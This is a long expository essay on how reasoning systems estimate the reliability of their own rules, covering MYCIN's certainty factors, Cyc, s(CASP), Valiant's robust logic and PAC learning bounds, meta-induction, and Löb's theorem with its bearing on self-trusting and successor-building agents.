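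Weighing danger as well as frequency is reasonable in a program that recommends drugs, but it makes the numbers almost impossible to check. If only a few burned patients turned out to have *Pseudomonas*, the expert could reply that her number reflected the danger and not the frequency. A forecaster's 80% can be checked against the weather because it expresses only a probability.

The builders disagreed about all this, and the book reprints their emails from February 1976. Victor Yu, a doctor, was writing MYCIN's rules for meningitis and assigning factors in steps of 0.05, some of them below the cut-off. He had first adjusted the numbers until the program behaved as he wanted. Once he had a scale that worked, he kept to it, and if the program then went wrong, he looked for missing medical information.

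Bill Clancey objected that nobody had a feel for the difference between a factor of 0.05 and one of 0.1. He also doubted that anyone could weigh a clue without knowing what other clues would be present. Under MYCIN's arithmetic, six weak signs of a fungal infection might add up to a strong case, but a doctor who saw all six together would think they made no sense and ask why the patient had been given a certain drug. Jan Aikins passed on a Stanford specialist's warning that East Coast experts would probably choose different numbers. She wanted the factors to give doctors only a common-sense idea of how valid a rule was, and feared that defining them more strictly would invite disagreement.

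Yu's early adjustments informally used a track record, since he compared the program's answers with answers he trusted. Most of the other factors came from experts' impressions, though a few, such as those relating a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, came from published statistics.

### Rounding the numbers

MYCIN performed well despite these problems. In 1979 Yu and colleagues published an evaluation in which eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing their source. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. This is good evidence about MYCIN as a whole on cases of this kind, but we can't tell from it which rules were reliable or whether the certainty factors contributed to the success.

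Clancey and Greg Cooper tested the factors directly in the same year, using the same ten cases. MYCIN stored certainty on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They rounded every rule's factor to a coarser scale, ran the cases again, and looked for changes in the list of likely organisms and in the recommended treatment. With five intervals, for instance, the only possible values were 0, 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives these results:

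| Intervals on the scale | Cases with the same organisms and treatment | Cases with different organisms but the same treatment | Cases with different organisms and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Even with two intervals, where every factor became 0, 0.5 or 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment as with the original factors. The builders concluded that experts needed no more than four or five grades of evidence, and that a rule writer did not need to worry whether a factor should be 0.7 or 0.8.

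Rounding to the finer scales was a weaker test than it seems. Apart from rules that were certain, MYCIN's certainty factors clustered around 0.2 and 0.8, and rounding to ten or five intervals leaves both values unchanged. The two-interval scale was a severe test because it rounded 0.2 to 0 and 0.8 to 1, so a typical weak rule had no effect and a typical strong rule was treated as certain.

The experiment shows that MYCIN didn't need precise certainty factors, but it doesn't show that a system can do without information about how reliable its rules are. Rounding never puts a weaker rule above a stronger one, so every version of the program kept the experts' ranking of the rules, apart from ties. A test of whether the ranking mattered would have shuffled the factors or given every rule the same one. The experiment also counted changes in the answers without measuring whether the new answers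 were worse.

MYCIN had other features that made precision unimportant. Its chains of inference were short, many premises were certain, and often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so errors had little chance to build up. One antibiotic also works against many organisms, so the treatment could stay the same when the list of organisms changed. Barclay Adams, who published a critique of the method in 1976, noted that errors might matter more in other subjects. If MYCIN had been required to name the single most likely organism, there would have been reason to doubt that it was the one with the highest factor. How much a system needs to know about its rules therefore depends partly on how people will use its conclusions.

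### Evidence counted twice

Certainty factors came into common use in rule-based systems. David Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that their original definition is inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have a disease. By the original definition, a sign with a factor of 0.6 raises the probability to 64%, and a sign with a factor of 0.5 raises it to 55%. Suppose the two signs also occur independently of each other, both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with both signs then has about a 95% probability of having the disease. That corresponds to a factor of about 0.95, but MYCIN's formula gives 0.8.

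Heckerman proposed keeping the formulas and changing the definition. He found that certainty factors make sense as transformations of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a piece of evidence occurs when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If a sign is L times as common among patients with the disease, and L is at least 1, one suitable definition is

CF = 1 − 1/L.

A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 5, which corresponds to a factor of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. So MYCIN's formula for combining two supporting rules is equivalent to multiplying their likelihood ratios.

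Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. A high fever and a high white cell count tend to occur together because both reflect how severe an infection is. In the extreme case where the white cell count adds no information once the doctor knows about the fever, the combined ratio should stay at 2.5. For a disease with a prior probability of 10%, a ratio of 2.5 raises the probability to 22%, whereas a ratio of 5 raises it to 36%.

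How a writer laid out the rules could create the same problem. MYCIN didn't allow a rule of the form "if A or B or C, then D", so the writer had to split it into three. If each of the three has a factor of 0.5 and A, B and C are all true, D gets 0.875, even if the expert would have given the single rule 0.5. Enough weak rules can push almost any conclusion towards certainty, and twenty-two rules with a factor of 0.1 are enough to reach 0.9.

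MYCIN's builders deliberately made dependence more common by seeking several overlapping lines of evidence for each conclusion, so that a missing test result or a wrong rule would not ruin a diagnosis. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that this conflicts with the independence assumption, and that the program could not by itself avoid using the same information twice. The builders relied on the people writing and reviewing the rules to group related clues or lower their certainty factors. MYCIN therefore could not reason about which of its rules tended to be right or wrong together, which was part of what people had to know to trust it.

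Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, recommend using belief networks instead of certainty factors. A belief network is a diagram in which arrows connect facts that depend on each other directly, with a table of probabilities for each fact given the facts that point to it. A designer can draw fever and white cell count as two effects of one infection, and the calculation then accounts for the connection. Heckerman and Shortliffe argue that this overcomes many of the limitations of certainty factors. Belief networks also require more probabilities from the expert, and the MYCIN team had given up on a full probabilistic treatment because their doctors couldn't supply that many numbers.

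### Rules about rules

A certainty factor is a note on one rule. Randall Davis wanted programs to reason about their rules more generally, and in the 1970s he wrote TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN that helped experts add to and correct its knowledge. TEIRESIAS contained meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to use. *On the Efficiency of Meta-level Inference* (van Harmelen, 1989) contrasts the medical advice "use inexpensive blood tests before expensive blood tests" with the meta-rule "use rules that mention inexpensive blood tests before rules that mention expensive ones."

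Davis (1980), in *Meta-Rules*, starts from a problem he calls saturation. A program with a large store of knowledge may find a hundred rules that could help with its current question, far too many to try blindly. TEIRESIAS therefore added a stage between finding the relevant rules and applying them, in which meta-rules could remove some rules from the list or reorder the rest. The program applied meta-rules with the same inference engine that it used for medical questions. The design also allowed meta-rules about meta-rules, and so on to any level.

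In practice the regress never started. Davis wrote only about a dozen meta-rules, and said that the mechanism had "somewhat the character of a solution looking for a problem". MYCIN was still small enough to try every relevant rule. When a program adds up all the evidence, reordering the evidence saves time at best and does not change the total. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the one or two meta-rules that made good medical sense could be written into the medical rules. Van Harmelen later measured how much time programs spend reasoning about their own rules, and found it to be a significant problem.

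Davis's meta-rules were about control in Cox and Raja's sense, because the program used them to judge which rules would be useful. A meta-rule can affect whether a conclusion is true if it removes a rule that doesn't apply to the patient, much as learning about the red lamp removes the support for "it looks red, so it is red". But a meta-rule that only puts cheap tests first contains no information about whether the tests are accurate.

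TEIRESIAS also had a feature that came closer to checking reliability. It built rule models, which summarised what the existing rules about a certain kind of conclusion had in common, and compared each new rule with the relevant model. Suppose nearly every rule that identified an organism from the site of the infection also mentioned a stain result. If an expert entered a rule that left out the stain, TEIRESIAS could point out the difference and prompt her to check whether she had forgotten something.

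Comparing a new rule with existing ones is useful for catching slips, but it doesn't test the rule against patients. If all the old rules share a mistake, a new rule that avoids it will look odd, and the program will prompt the expert to make it match the others, even though it may be the only correct one.

### Cyc: true by default

MYCIN covered a few kinds of infection. Douglas Lenat's Cyc, a project that has lasted four decades, is an attempt to write down the common sense that people use in all areas of life. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) say that Cyc contains tens of millions of hand-written assertions and rules, which took 2,000 person-years of work. They call almost all of this knowledge "true by default", meaning that it holds unless there is an exception. For example, an animal has one head by default, but two-headed calves and mythical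 creatures such as hydras and Cerberus are exceptions.

In their main example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc can conclude from six rules that the person is smiling. The rules include that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people smile when something makes them happy. The logic is valid, but several of the rules have exceptions, so the result is a strong argument and not a proof. Lenat and Marcus call the conclusion extremely likely. They also warn that a long chain of steps that are each usually true can lead to an error, and "true by default" doesn't distinguish a rule that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 99.9% of the time.

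Cyc also keeps track of how far a rule can be trusted by limiting where it applies. The project sorts its assertions into about 10,000 named contexts, which can stand for periods, places, activities, works of fiction or a group's beliefs. Cyc can name several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in the real world. When a new assertion appears to contradict an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it, who can often resolve the conflict by working out that each is true in a different context. Cyc also has rules about contexts, which help it decide where a conclusion holds when its premises come from two different contexts.

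Limiting a rule to a context makes it more reliable, as confining the pavement rule to quiet residential streets would. But someone has to think of the exceptions, such as fish markets, beforehand.

Cyc also collects arguments on both sides of a question and applies meta-level rules to choose between them. Lenat and Marcus imagine Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, which suggests that Fred does too. But if most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque, that suggests Fred speaks Basque, and Cyc chooses this argument because it is more specific. The tired doctor faced the same choice between a record of all her diagnoses and a record of those she made without sleep. Preferring the narrower class is sensible when the information about it is good. However, most people in the real Vitoria speak Spanish at home, so a program that stored the premise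 about Basque as a fact would follow a good meta-rule to the wrong answer.

For each argument, Cyc can show every step and where each fact and rule it used came from. This record would help someone trace and correct the mistake about Vitoria, but it would not alert anyone to the mistake, because the origin of a false assertion can be as well documented as that of a true one.

### What Lenat and Marcus ask for

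Lenat and Marcus list 16 capabilities that a general AI system should have if people are to trust it where mistakes have serious consequences. The twelfth is "meta-knowledge and meta-reasoning". They say a trustworthy reasoner should be able to reason about its own knowledge, ideally including the history and source of each fact and rule of thumb. It should know accurately what it does and doesn't know and how good it is at various tasks, and it should not offer a wild guess as readily as a well-supported conclusion. They also want it to think critically about when to trust a source, to pause and consider whether its current approach is working, and to be able to explain why it changed its mind.

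This is close to the strongest version of the argument about reliability, in which the system itself must know how reliable its rules are. Lenat and Marcus limit it in a footnote, acknowledging that calculators and calendar programs lack almost all of the 16 capabilities but are still useful because people understand when to trust them. The kitchen thermometer is therefore not a counterexample to their list. They would apply the requirement to general systems that must handle whatever comes up.

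Cyc's language allows statements about other statements, and about what the program is trying to do at a given moment and why. The program has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, some for narrow jobs such as balancing chemical equations, and it interrupts modules that run longer than their own estimates.

One story in the paper shows the limits of this self-management. Cyc had a general theorem prover that served as a last resort when no specialised module could make progress. Lenat writes that his team, rather than Cyc itself, noticed that the prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and then found that this had been going on for decades. The team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

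### The objection from s(CASP)

Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* that Cyc falls short on the twelfth requirement. They grant that Cyc has reasoners that reason about its reasoning, but object that it treats everything in its knowledge base as fact because people built it.

As stated, the objection goes a little too far, because Cyc treats most of its rules as defaults, allows exceptions, and can set a rule aside when there is a better argument. But the objection is right about where the defaults come from. A person writes each one, checks that it is generally true and decides where it belongs. Lenat and Marcus describe no procedure for counting how often a default has led to a false conclusion and trusting it less afterwards. Cyc has a very good record of where each rule came from,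 but it lacks Hume's "history of all the instances".

Tudor and colleagues prefer their own system, s(CASP), which is open source. It works backwards from a question to the rules and facts that would answer it, and produces a tree showing how it reached its answer. When it can't prove a claim, it can try to prove the negation and show the steps, so it can explain failures as well as successes. It also tracks whether a conclusion depends on established facts or on an assumption made along the way.

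These advantages help anyone who wants to inspect an argument, but they don't answer the objection to Cyc. If someone writes an s(CASP) program that contains the false premise about Vitoria, the program will build a correct tree on top of it, and nothing in the tree will indicate that the premise is false. Alongside s(CASP), Tudor and colleagues use a group of programs that learn default rules and their exceptions from examples. These programs could help, because rules learned from data can have a measured error rate.

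Their comparison of the systems also needs some caution. They grade s(CASP) themselves and find that it fully meets 17 of 18 requirements (the original 16 and two they added) and partly meets the other, analogy. They mark Cyc as failing on meta-knowledge and meta-reasoning, although their text says it has a limited form of this ability. They give s(CASP) full marks for being "broadly and deeply knowledgeable" and give Cyc none, but they list building a large base of common-sense knowledge "like Cyc already possesses" as future work.

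Cyc's figures also need outside confirmation, because they come from the project itself, in a paper that its founder, Lenat, wrote with Marcus. Tudor and colleagues complain that because Cyc is proprietary, it is hard to say how much it knows, and that without access they cannot verify whether it meets the requirement of explicit ethical principles. A complete record of where each rule came from is less useful to people who cannot inspect it. MYCIN's builders published their rules, experiments and arguments with one another, so readers forty years later can still work out where the numbers came from and see that some of them meant little.

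## Robust logic: learned rules with a measured error rate

Nobody counted how often the rules in MYCIN or Cyc turned out to be wrong. A program that learns its rules from examples can measure how often each rule fails by testing it on the examples. The Harvard computer scientist Leslie Valiant built a system of reasoning on this idea in *Robust Logics* (2000). The program learns rules from data, attaches to each one a limit on how often it fails, and uses those limits to work out how far to trust a conclusion that depends on several rules. Valiant wanted the rules to agree approximately with each other and with the world, without needing a programmer to be all-knowing and perfectly consistent.

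### Probably approximately correct

The limits come from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory that Valiant began in 1984 with *A Theory of the Learnable*.

Suppose a clinic has the records of patients picked at random. Each record shows which of 20 symptoms the patient had and whether a laboratory found a certain infection. A program looks for a rule of the form "a patient has the infection if and only if she has all of these symptoms". Each symptom is either included in the rule or left out, so there are 2^20 possible rules, or about a million. The program tries them until it finds one that makes no mistakes on the records.

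This rule may still be wrong about other patients. The records could easily lack a rare exception, so we can only expect the program to find a rule that is *approximately* correct, meaning wrong about at most a share ε of patients. The records could also be unrepresentative by chance, so the program will only *probably* find such a rule, with at most a probability δ of failing.

Take first a single rule that someone wrote down before looking at the records. If it is wrong about more than a share ε of patients, the chance that it makes no mistakes on m random records is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

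m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.01, that means 461 records. *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (Ge and Juba, 2026) gives this proof for a single rule.

The clinic's program tries a million rules, and some bad ones could pass by luck. If every candidate were wrong about 1% of patients, about 10,000 of them would get through 461 records without a mistake. With H candidates, the chance that at least one bad rule passes is at most H times the chance for a single rule, so the program needs

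m ≥ (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ)).

With a million candidates and the same ε and δ, about 1,850 records are needed. This number grows with the logarithm of H, so doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 records. Halving ε doubles the number of records needed.

δ describes the method, not the particular rule it produces. If many clinics each drew their own records, on average no more than one in a hundred would end up with a rule that is wrong too often, and that clinic could not tell from its records. Everyone also has to trust that the records are a random sample of the patients the rule will be used on, and that the laboratory's results were correct.

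When every candidate rule makes some mistakes, the program can estimate each rule's error rate by counting its mistakes, but a precise estimate requires much more data. For one rule, the program needs about 23,000 records to limit the chance of underestimating the error rate by more than one percentage point to 1%.

### Adding up the errors

People can answer "Did Aristotle own a coffee making machine?" without having studied what Aristotle owned. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, presumes that they do it by chaining rules they learned separately, and he designed robust logic to do the same. A program that uses robust logic represents a situation as a "scene", a list of objects and the relations between them. In one of his scenes, Bob has insulted Joe, and Sue likes Joe. If the program has learned that people take revenge on anyone who insults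 someone they like, it adds to the scene that Sue takes revenge on Bob, and other rules can then use that fact.

If two rules are each 90% accurate, Valiant says, a bound such as 80% is justified for the conclusion. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, shows that the same arithmetic works for any valid deduction. If the premises fail in at most shares ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_k of situations, the conclusion fails in at most

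ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

of them. A valid deduction can have a false conclusion only where at least one premise is false, and those situations cannot add up to more than the sum. The learned rules count as premises here, and the failures don't have to be independent.

A conclusion that relies on three rules, each of which fails at most 1% of the time, therefore fails at most 3% of the time. With fifty such rules the limit is 50%, and with a hundred it is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

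The true figure is often much lower because, as in the ten-step chain, failures can coincide or leave the conclusion true. If fifty rules fail independently, at least one fails in about 39% of situations. But Juba proves that the bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the situations. If no premise follows from the others and the errors sum to less than 1, there is some distribution of situations in which the failures never coincide.

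The chances of drawing an unlucky sample also add up across rules. To be 99% sure that a chain of fifty rules fails at most 1% of the time, the designer could set both ε and δ to 0.0002 for each rule. With a million candidates for each rule, that requires about 112,000 examples.

### Testing the conclusion directly

Juba has a way to avoid adding up errors. In his example, all the birds in an aviary fly unless they are penguins, and all penguins eat fish. A visitor at feeding time sees that most of the birds don't seem to eat fish, but cannot see whether they fly. Together, the background knowledge and the observations are enough to show that most of the birds can fly, though neither is enough alone.

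For each example, Juba's program tries to prove the conclusion from the observed facts and the background knowledge. For instance, if a bird doesn't eat fish, the program can infer that it isn't a penguin and therefore flies. If the proof succeeds for 85% of the birds in the sample, the program estimates that at least 85% of all the birds fly. With a sample of about 920 birds, the chance of overestimating the share that fly by more than five percentage points is at most 1%.

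The program never writes down a general rule such as "most birds here don't eat fish", and it doesn't need an error rate for each premise. If fifty premises each fail 1% of the time, but nearly always on the same examples, the program will measure a success rate of about 99% for the proof. This seems a better way to measure a conclusion's reliability than adding up fifty separate error estimates, provided someone knows in advance which conclusion to test.

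This approach makes imperfect rules useful. Planning programs often assume that nothing changes unless an action changes it, but in a real house a draught or a cat can change things too. Juba suggests treating such assumptions as true in all but a small share of situations.

Nobody can inspect a rule that the program never wrote down, but Ge and Juba's 2026 method produces an explicit proof, so a reader can check the logic and see which premises came from data. It can also learn statements about every object, such as "all squirrels are grey", without checking each squirrel separately.

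Such statements are difficult to test because an example usually shows only part of a situation. If the only squirrel that isn't grey always stays out of sight, the data will look the same whether the rule is true or false, and more data won't help. Ge and Juba therefore assume that whenever a rule fails, the example shows the failure with probability at least r, and they prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. The sample then has to be 1/r times as large, so for r = 0.1 the 461 examples for a single rule become about 4,600. The value of r has to come from outside the data, perhaps from knowing how the observers collected them.

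### A rule that is always wrong and holds 99.5% of the time

If 5 patients in 1,000 are allergic to penicillin, the rule "if a patient is allergic to penicillin, penicillin is safe for her" holds for 99.5% of patients, although it is wrong every time it applies. In logic, the rule is true of the 995 patients who are not allergic because its "if" part is false for them.

A sample of 1,850 patients would include about nine with the allergy, so a learner that rejects any rule with a mistake would almost certainly reject this one. A learner that tolerates mistakes in 1% of cases would almost certainly accept it. If only 1 patient in 10,000 had the allergy, 83% of such samples would contain no allergic patient, so even the strict learner would usually accept the rule.

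*Beliefs and Probability in Bacchus' l.p. Logic* (2017) gives an example of the same flaw. The rules in the example hold for at least 95% of a population, yet they imply that a person known to be innocent is condemned with a probability above 0.95, even though no innocent person in that population is condemned.

If a rule fails in at most a share ε of all situations and applies in a share p of them, it can be wrong in up to ε/p of the cases where it applies. With an overall limit of 1%, a rule that applies half the time can be wrong in up to 2% of those cases, and a rule that applies to 1 patient in 200 can be wrong in all of them. To lower the limit for allergic patients to 1%, the clinic would need an overall ε of 0.00005 and about 370,000 records. Collecting the records of 1,850 allergic patients would be far easier.

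Error rates can't be added up along a chain of rules if each rule is measured only on the cases where it applies, although that is what people usually mean by a rule's reliability. For example, all penguins are birds, and perhaps 99% of the birds in a country fly, but no penguins do. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) shows that chaining conditional probabilities like this is invalid in general. To make it valid, someone has to measure the second rule on the cases that the first rule passes to it, which here means checking whether penguins fly. With many rules there are many combinations to check, and most will have few examples.

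The result also depends on what counts as one situation. Ge and Juba call the rule "all squirrels are grey" 90% valid if at least 90% of possible worlds contain no squirrel of another colour. Suppose each world is a forest with 1,000 squirrels, and each squirrel independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not being grey. Then 99.9% of squirrels are grey, but the rule holds in only about 37% of forests.

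In *Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning*, Ge, Juba and colleagues (2026) combine incomplete background knowledge with partly observed examples to find limits on probabilities and averages. In a lottery, if their program could look at a different ticket in each draw, it could pick the winner every time and greatly overestimate a ticket's chance of winning. They therefore make it follow the same tickets through all the draws.

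### When the world changes

All these limits assume that a rule will be applied to situations from the same source as the sample. If a new strain of the infection causes different symptoms, a rule learned from 1,850 old records could be wrong about nearly every patient, even if its limit was calculated correctly.

Chaining can itself cause a shift, because once a program has added its own conclusions to a scene, the next rule applies to a scene that differs from those it was learned from. Valiant's guarantee assumes that the rules still hold as the scene changes. His 2026 paper proposes using robust logic in language models by adding markers to their text that state who did what to whom. He gives a mathematical argument that models could learn rules from such text, but no experiments with the new markers, and says the proposal needs testing. He also says that nobody has a comparable guarantee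 for how current models chain reasoning through text.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz tries to avoid assuming that the future will resemble the past. In UC Irvine's *The Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2024), a talk abstract, he accepts Hume's point that no argument can show induction to be reliable without being circular. He claims instead that a method he calls meta-induction is optimal. It applies induction to competing methods of prediction, using their track records.

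The simplest version, which Schurz (2020) calls "imitate the best" in *Meta-Induction*, is to always follow the method with the best record so far. This can go badly wrong. Suppose two forecasters disagree every day, and whichever one you follow is wrong. After 1,000 days each has been wrong 500 times, but you have been wrong 1,000 times because you kept switching to the one about to fail.

Averaging their forecasts avoids this. Each forecaster, or each rule, starts with a weight of 1. After every round you multiply its weight by e^(−a × loss), where the loss runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible, and *a* sets how fast losses reduce the weight. Your own forecast is the weighted average of theirs. With a suitable *a*, your total loss over the 1,000 days would be about 509 instead of 1,000.

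This works against any sequence of events, including one that an enemy chooses. If there are N rules and T rounds, and *a* = √(8 ln N / T), your average loss exceeds that of the best single rule by at most

√(ln N / 2T).

The difference is called regret. For 10 rules and 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 3.4 percentage points, so if the best rule has an average loss of 20%, yours will be at most 23.4%. With a million rules, the limit would be 8.3 points. The proof requires the loss to be convex, meaning the loss of an averaged forecast is never more than the average of the separate losses.

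That condition excludes many decisions. A doctor can forecast a 70% chance of an allergy, but she must either give the patient penicillin or withhold it. She could choose at random, using the weights as probabilities, but then the limit applies only to her expected loss.

More importantly, the limit only covers how much worse you do than your best rule. If that rule is wrong 45% of the time, you may be wrong nearly as often or slightly more often. Schurz accepts that in a world where induction works badly, it may be only the "best of a bad lot". The limit also doesn't give the probability that the next forecast is right. Meta-induction therefore helps a system choose between conflicting rules, but not decide how confident to be or when to abstain. Robust logic can help with confidence, but only if the world stays the same.

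Schurz then argues that ordinary induction has had a better record than its rivals, so meta-induction favours it. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) extends the argument from single predictions to general claims.

A learner can also have low regret and still make many mistakes if the best rule keeps changing. If one rule is right for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and wrong for the rest, and another does the reverse, each is wrong half the time, so the limit on regret allows the learner to be wrong half the time too. *MetaCURL* (2024), a method for making decisions in changing environments, uses "sleeping experts", which are active only in some rounds. It compares the learner with each expert only while that expert is active, so an expert that starts at round 501 isn't judged on the first 500 rounds.

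Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objects that Schurz's argument has to work for a growing pool of methods, since scientists keep inventing new ones. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) shows how an average can include an infinite list of rules that join one after another. Each rule is assigned the average's loss for the rounds before it joins, so joining late neither helps nor hurts its score relative to the average. This answers part of the objection, but the list is fixed from the start.

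*Solomonoff induction* (2026) goes further and considers all the prediction methods a computer could carry out. It measures loss by the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. With ten forecasters who start with equal weights, the weighted average of their forecasts gives any sequence of events at least a tenth of the probability that the best of them gives it. Its total loss therefore exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, however long the sequence. A similar constant exists for each forecaster in the full pool, though it can be very large for one that starts with a tiny weight. No computer can calculate the average over the full pool, so a real system has to use a smaller pool, and the guarantee doesn't cover the methods left out.

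## Löb's theorem: why a logical system cannot vouch for itself

Learned rules make mistakes, so measuring their reliability requires counting those mistakes. The rules of a mathematical proof system are meant to make none, because if the axioms are true and the rules are sound, everything the system proves is true. A system that could prove this about itself could establish its rules' reliability without records or random samples. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem showing that no consistent system that can do ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself.

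### What the system would have to prove

Let S be a system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, and whose axioms a computer could list. In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to express statements about such a system's proofs within the system itself. He gave every formula and proof a code number, which turns "S has a proof of A" into a statement about numbers that logicians often write as □A.

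S would trust itself if it could prove, for every statement A,

□A → A,

or "if A is provable here, then A". Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, uses this scheme to express the soundness of S. A system can be sound without being able to prove the scheme.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is about one instance of the scheme, "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this instance amounts to "S does not prove 0 = 1". That means S is consistent, because a consistent system is one that never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel showed that if S is consistent, it cannot prove this instance.

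By Löb's theorem, for every sentence A, S can prove □A → A only if it can prove A. For example, take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. S can prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable here, it is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself, in which case nobody needs the assurance. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows, because if S could prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, it could also prove 0 = 1.

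### The proof

The proof uses three facts about provability in S:

1. If S proves A, then S proves □A. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, and S can carry it out.
2. S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone with a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A can join them to make a proof of B.
3. S proves □A → □□A. This is the first fact again, but now S itself can prove it.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's coding lets us construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then A", so S proves L ↔ (□L → A).

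Now suppose that S proves □A → A. Then S also proves A, as follows:

1. S proves L → (□L → A), which is half of the description of L.
2. By fact 1, S proves □(L → (□L → A)).
3. Using fact 2 twice, S proves □L → (□□L → □A).
4. By fact 3, S proves □L → □□L. Together with step 3, this gives □L → □A.
5. S proves □A → A by assumption, so it proves □L → A.
6. That is what L states, so S proves L.
7. By fact 1, S proves □L.
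8. Steps 5 and 7 together give A.

Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability (Ahrenbach, 2024, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*). If H amounts to "H is provable", S proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem S proves H, and H is true.

Even if a system could prove its own soundness, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is sound. Among systems like S, only the inconsistent ones can prove their own soundness, so such a proof would show that the system is inconsistent.

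Löb's theorem can also be useful, for example in a game where two programs can each cooperate or cheat. Each program can read the other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let A be "both cooperate". If A is provable, each program will find a proof and cooperate, so A is true. The code is enough to establish this implication, □A → A, without any general trust in S. By Löb's theorem A is provable, so both programs cooperate. Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

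### A machine that acts only on proofs

Weaver imagines a machine M that reasons in S and may take some action only after establishing a statement A. Suppose M may open a bridge only after proving that the bridge will carry the traffic. M builds an assistant to search for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has found one. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly in S, so it knows □A. But M has no general way to infer A from □A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

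M can have the same problem without an assistant. It may find a short proof that a proof of A exists, even though the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out.

An easy remedy is to let M act on □A as well as on A. This solves both problems but leaves two others that Weaver describes. First, M might prove "A or □A" without proving either part. The bridge is safe in both cases, yet M is not allowed to open it. Second, the bridge's safety might instead depend on an infinite list of conditions A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. M might prove that every condition is provable and still be unable to prove that they all hold.

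This last problem arises for every choice of S. Let A(n) be "n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that every A(n) is provable, by considering two cases. If n is not the code of such a proof, a finite calculation shows it. If n is the code of such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If S could then conclude that every A(n) is true, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

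### Building a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem for a machine that designs its own replacement. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a machine controls the gates of a dam and opens one only after proving in a system T that doing so won't flood the town. It designs a faster replacement that follows the same rule and also uses T. Before switching the replacement on, the machine has to prove in T that nothing the replacement does will flood the town. The replacement will open a gate only if T proves that opening it is safe. To conclude that opening the gate *is* safe, the machine needs □A → A, where A is the statement "opening this gate is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove □A → A only if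 it already proves A. The machine could check each decision separately, but it would then have to do all the replacement's reasoning in advance.

Even if the engineers are sure that T is sound, a machine that acts only on proofs in T cannot use that fact, because T does not prove it. The engineers could add an exception that lets the machine approve any successor with the same goal and the same T. That exception would rest on the engineers' own trust in T, and it would not cover a successor with a better proof system.

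Another possibility is to stop requiring proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

### A stronger system for every weaker one

S cannot prove its own soundness, but a stronger system can prove that S is sound. For example, if T₀ is Peano arithmetic, we can form T₁ by adding to T₀, for every statement A in the language of arithmetic, the axiom "if T₀ proves A, then A". T₁ proves that T₀ is sound, but Löb's theorem also applies to T₁, so proving that T₁ is sound requires a stronger system T₂, and so on.

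The system that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the other numbered systems proves each of them sound, but it can't prove itself sound, so the series continues beyond it. Alan Turing studied such series in 1939, adding a statement of consistency at each stage, and Solomon Feferman studied stronger versions in 1962.

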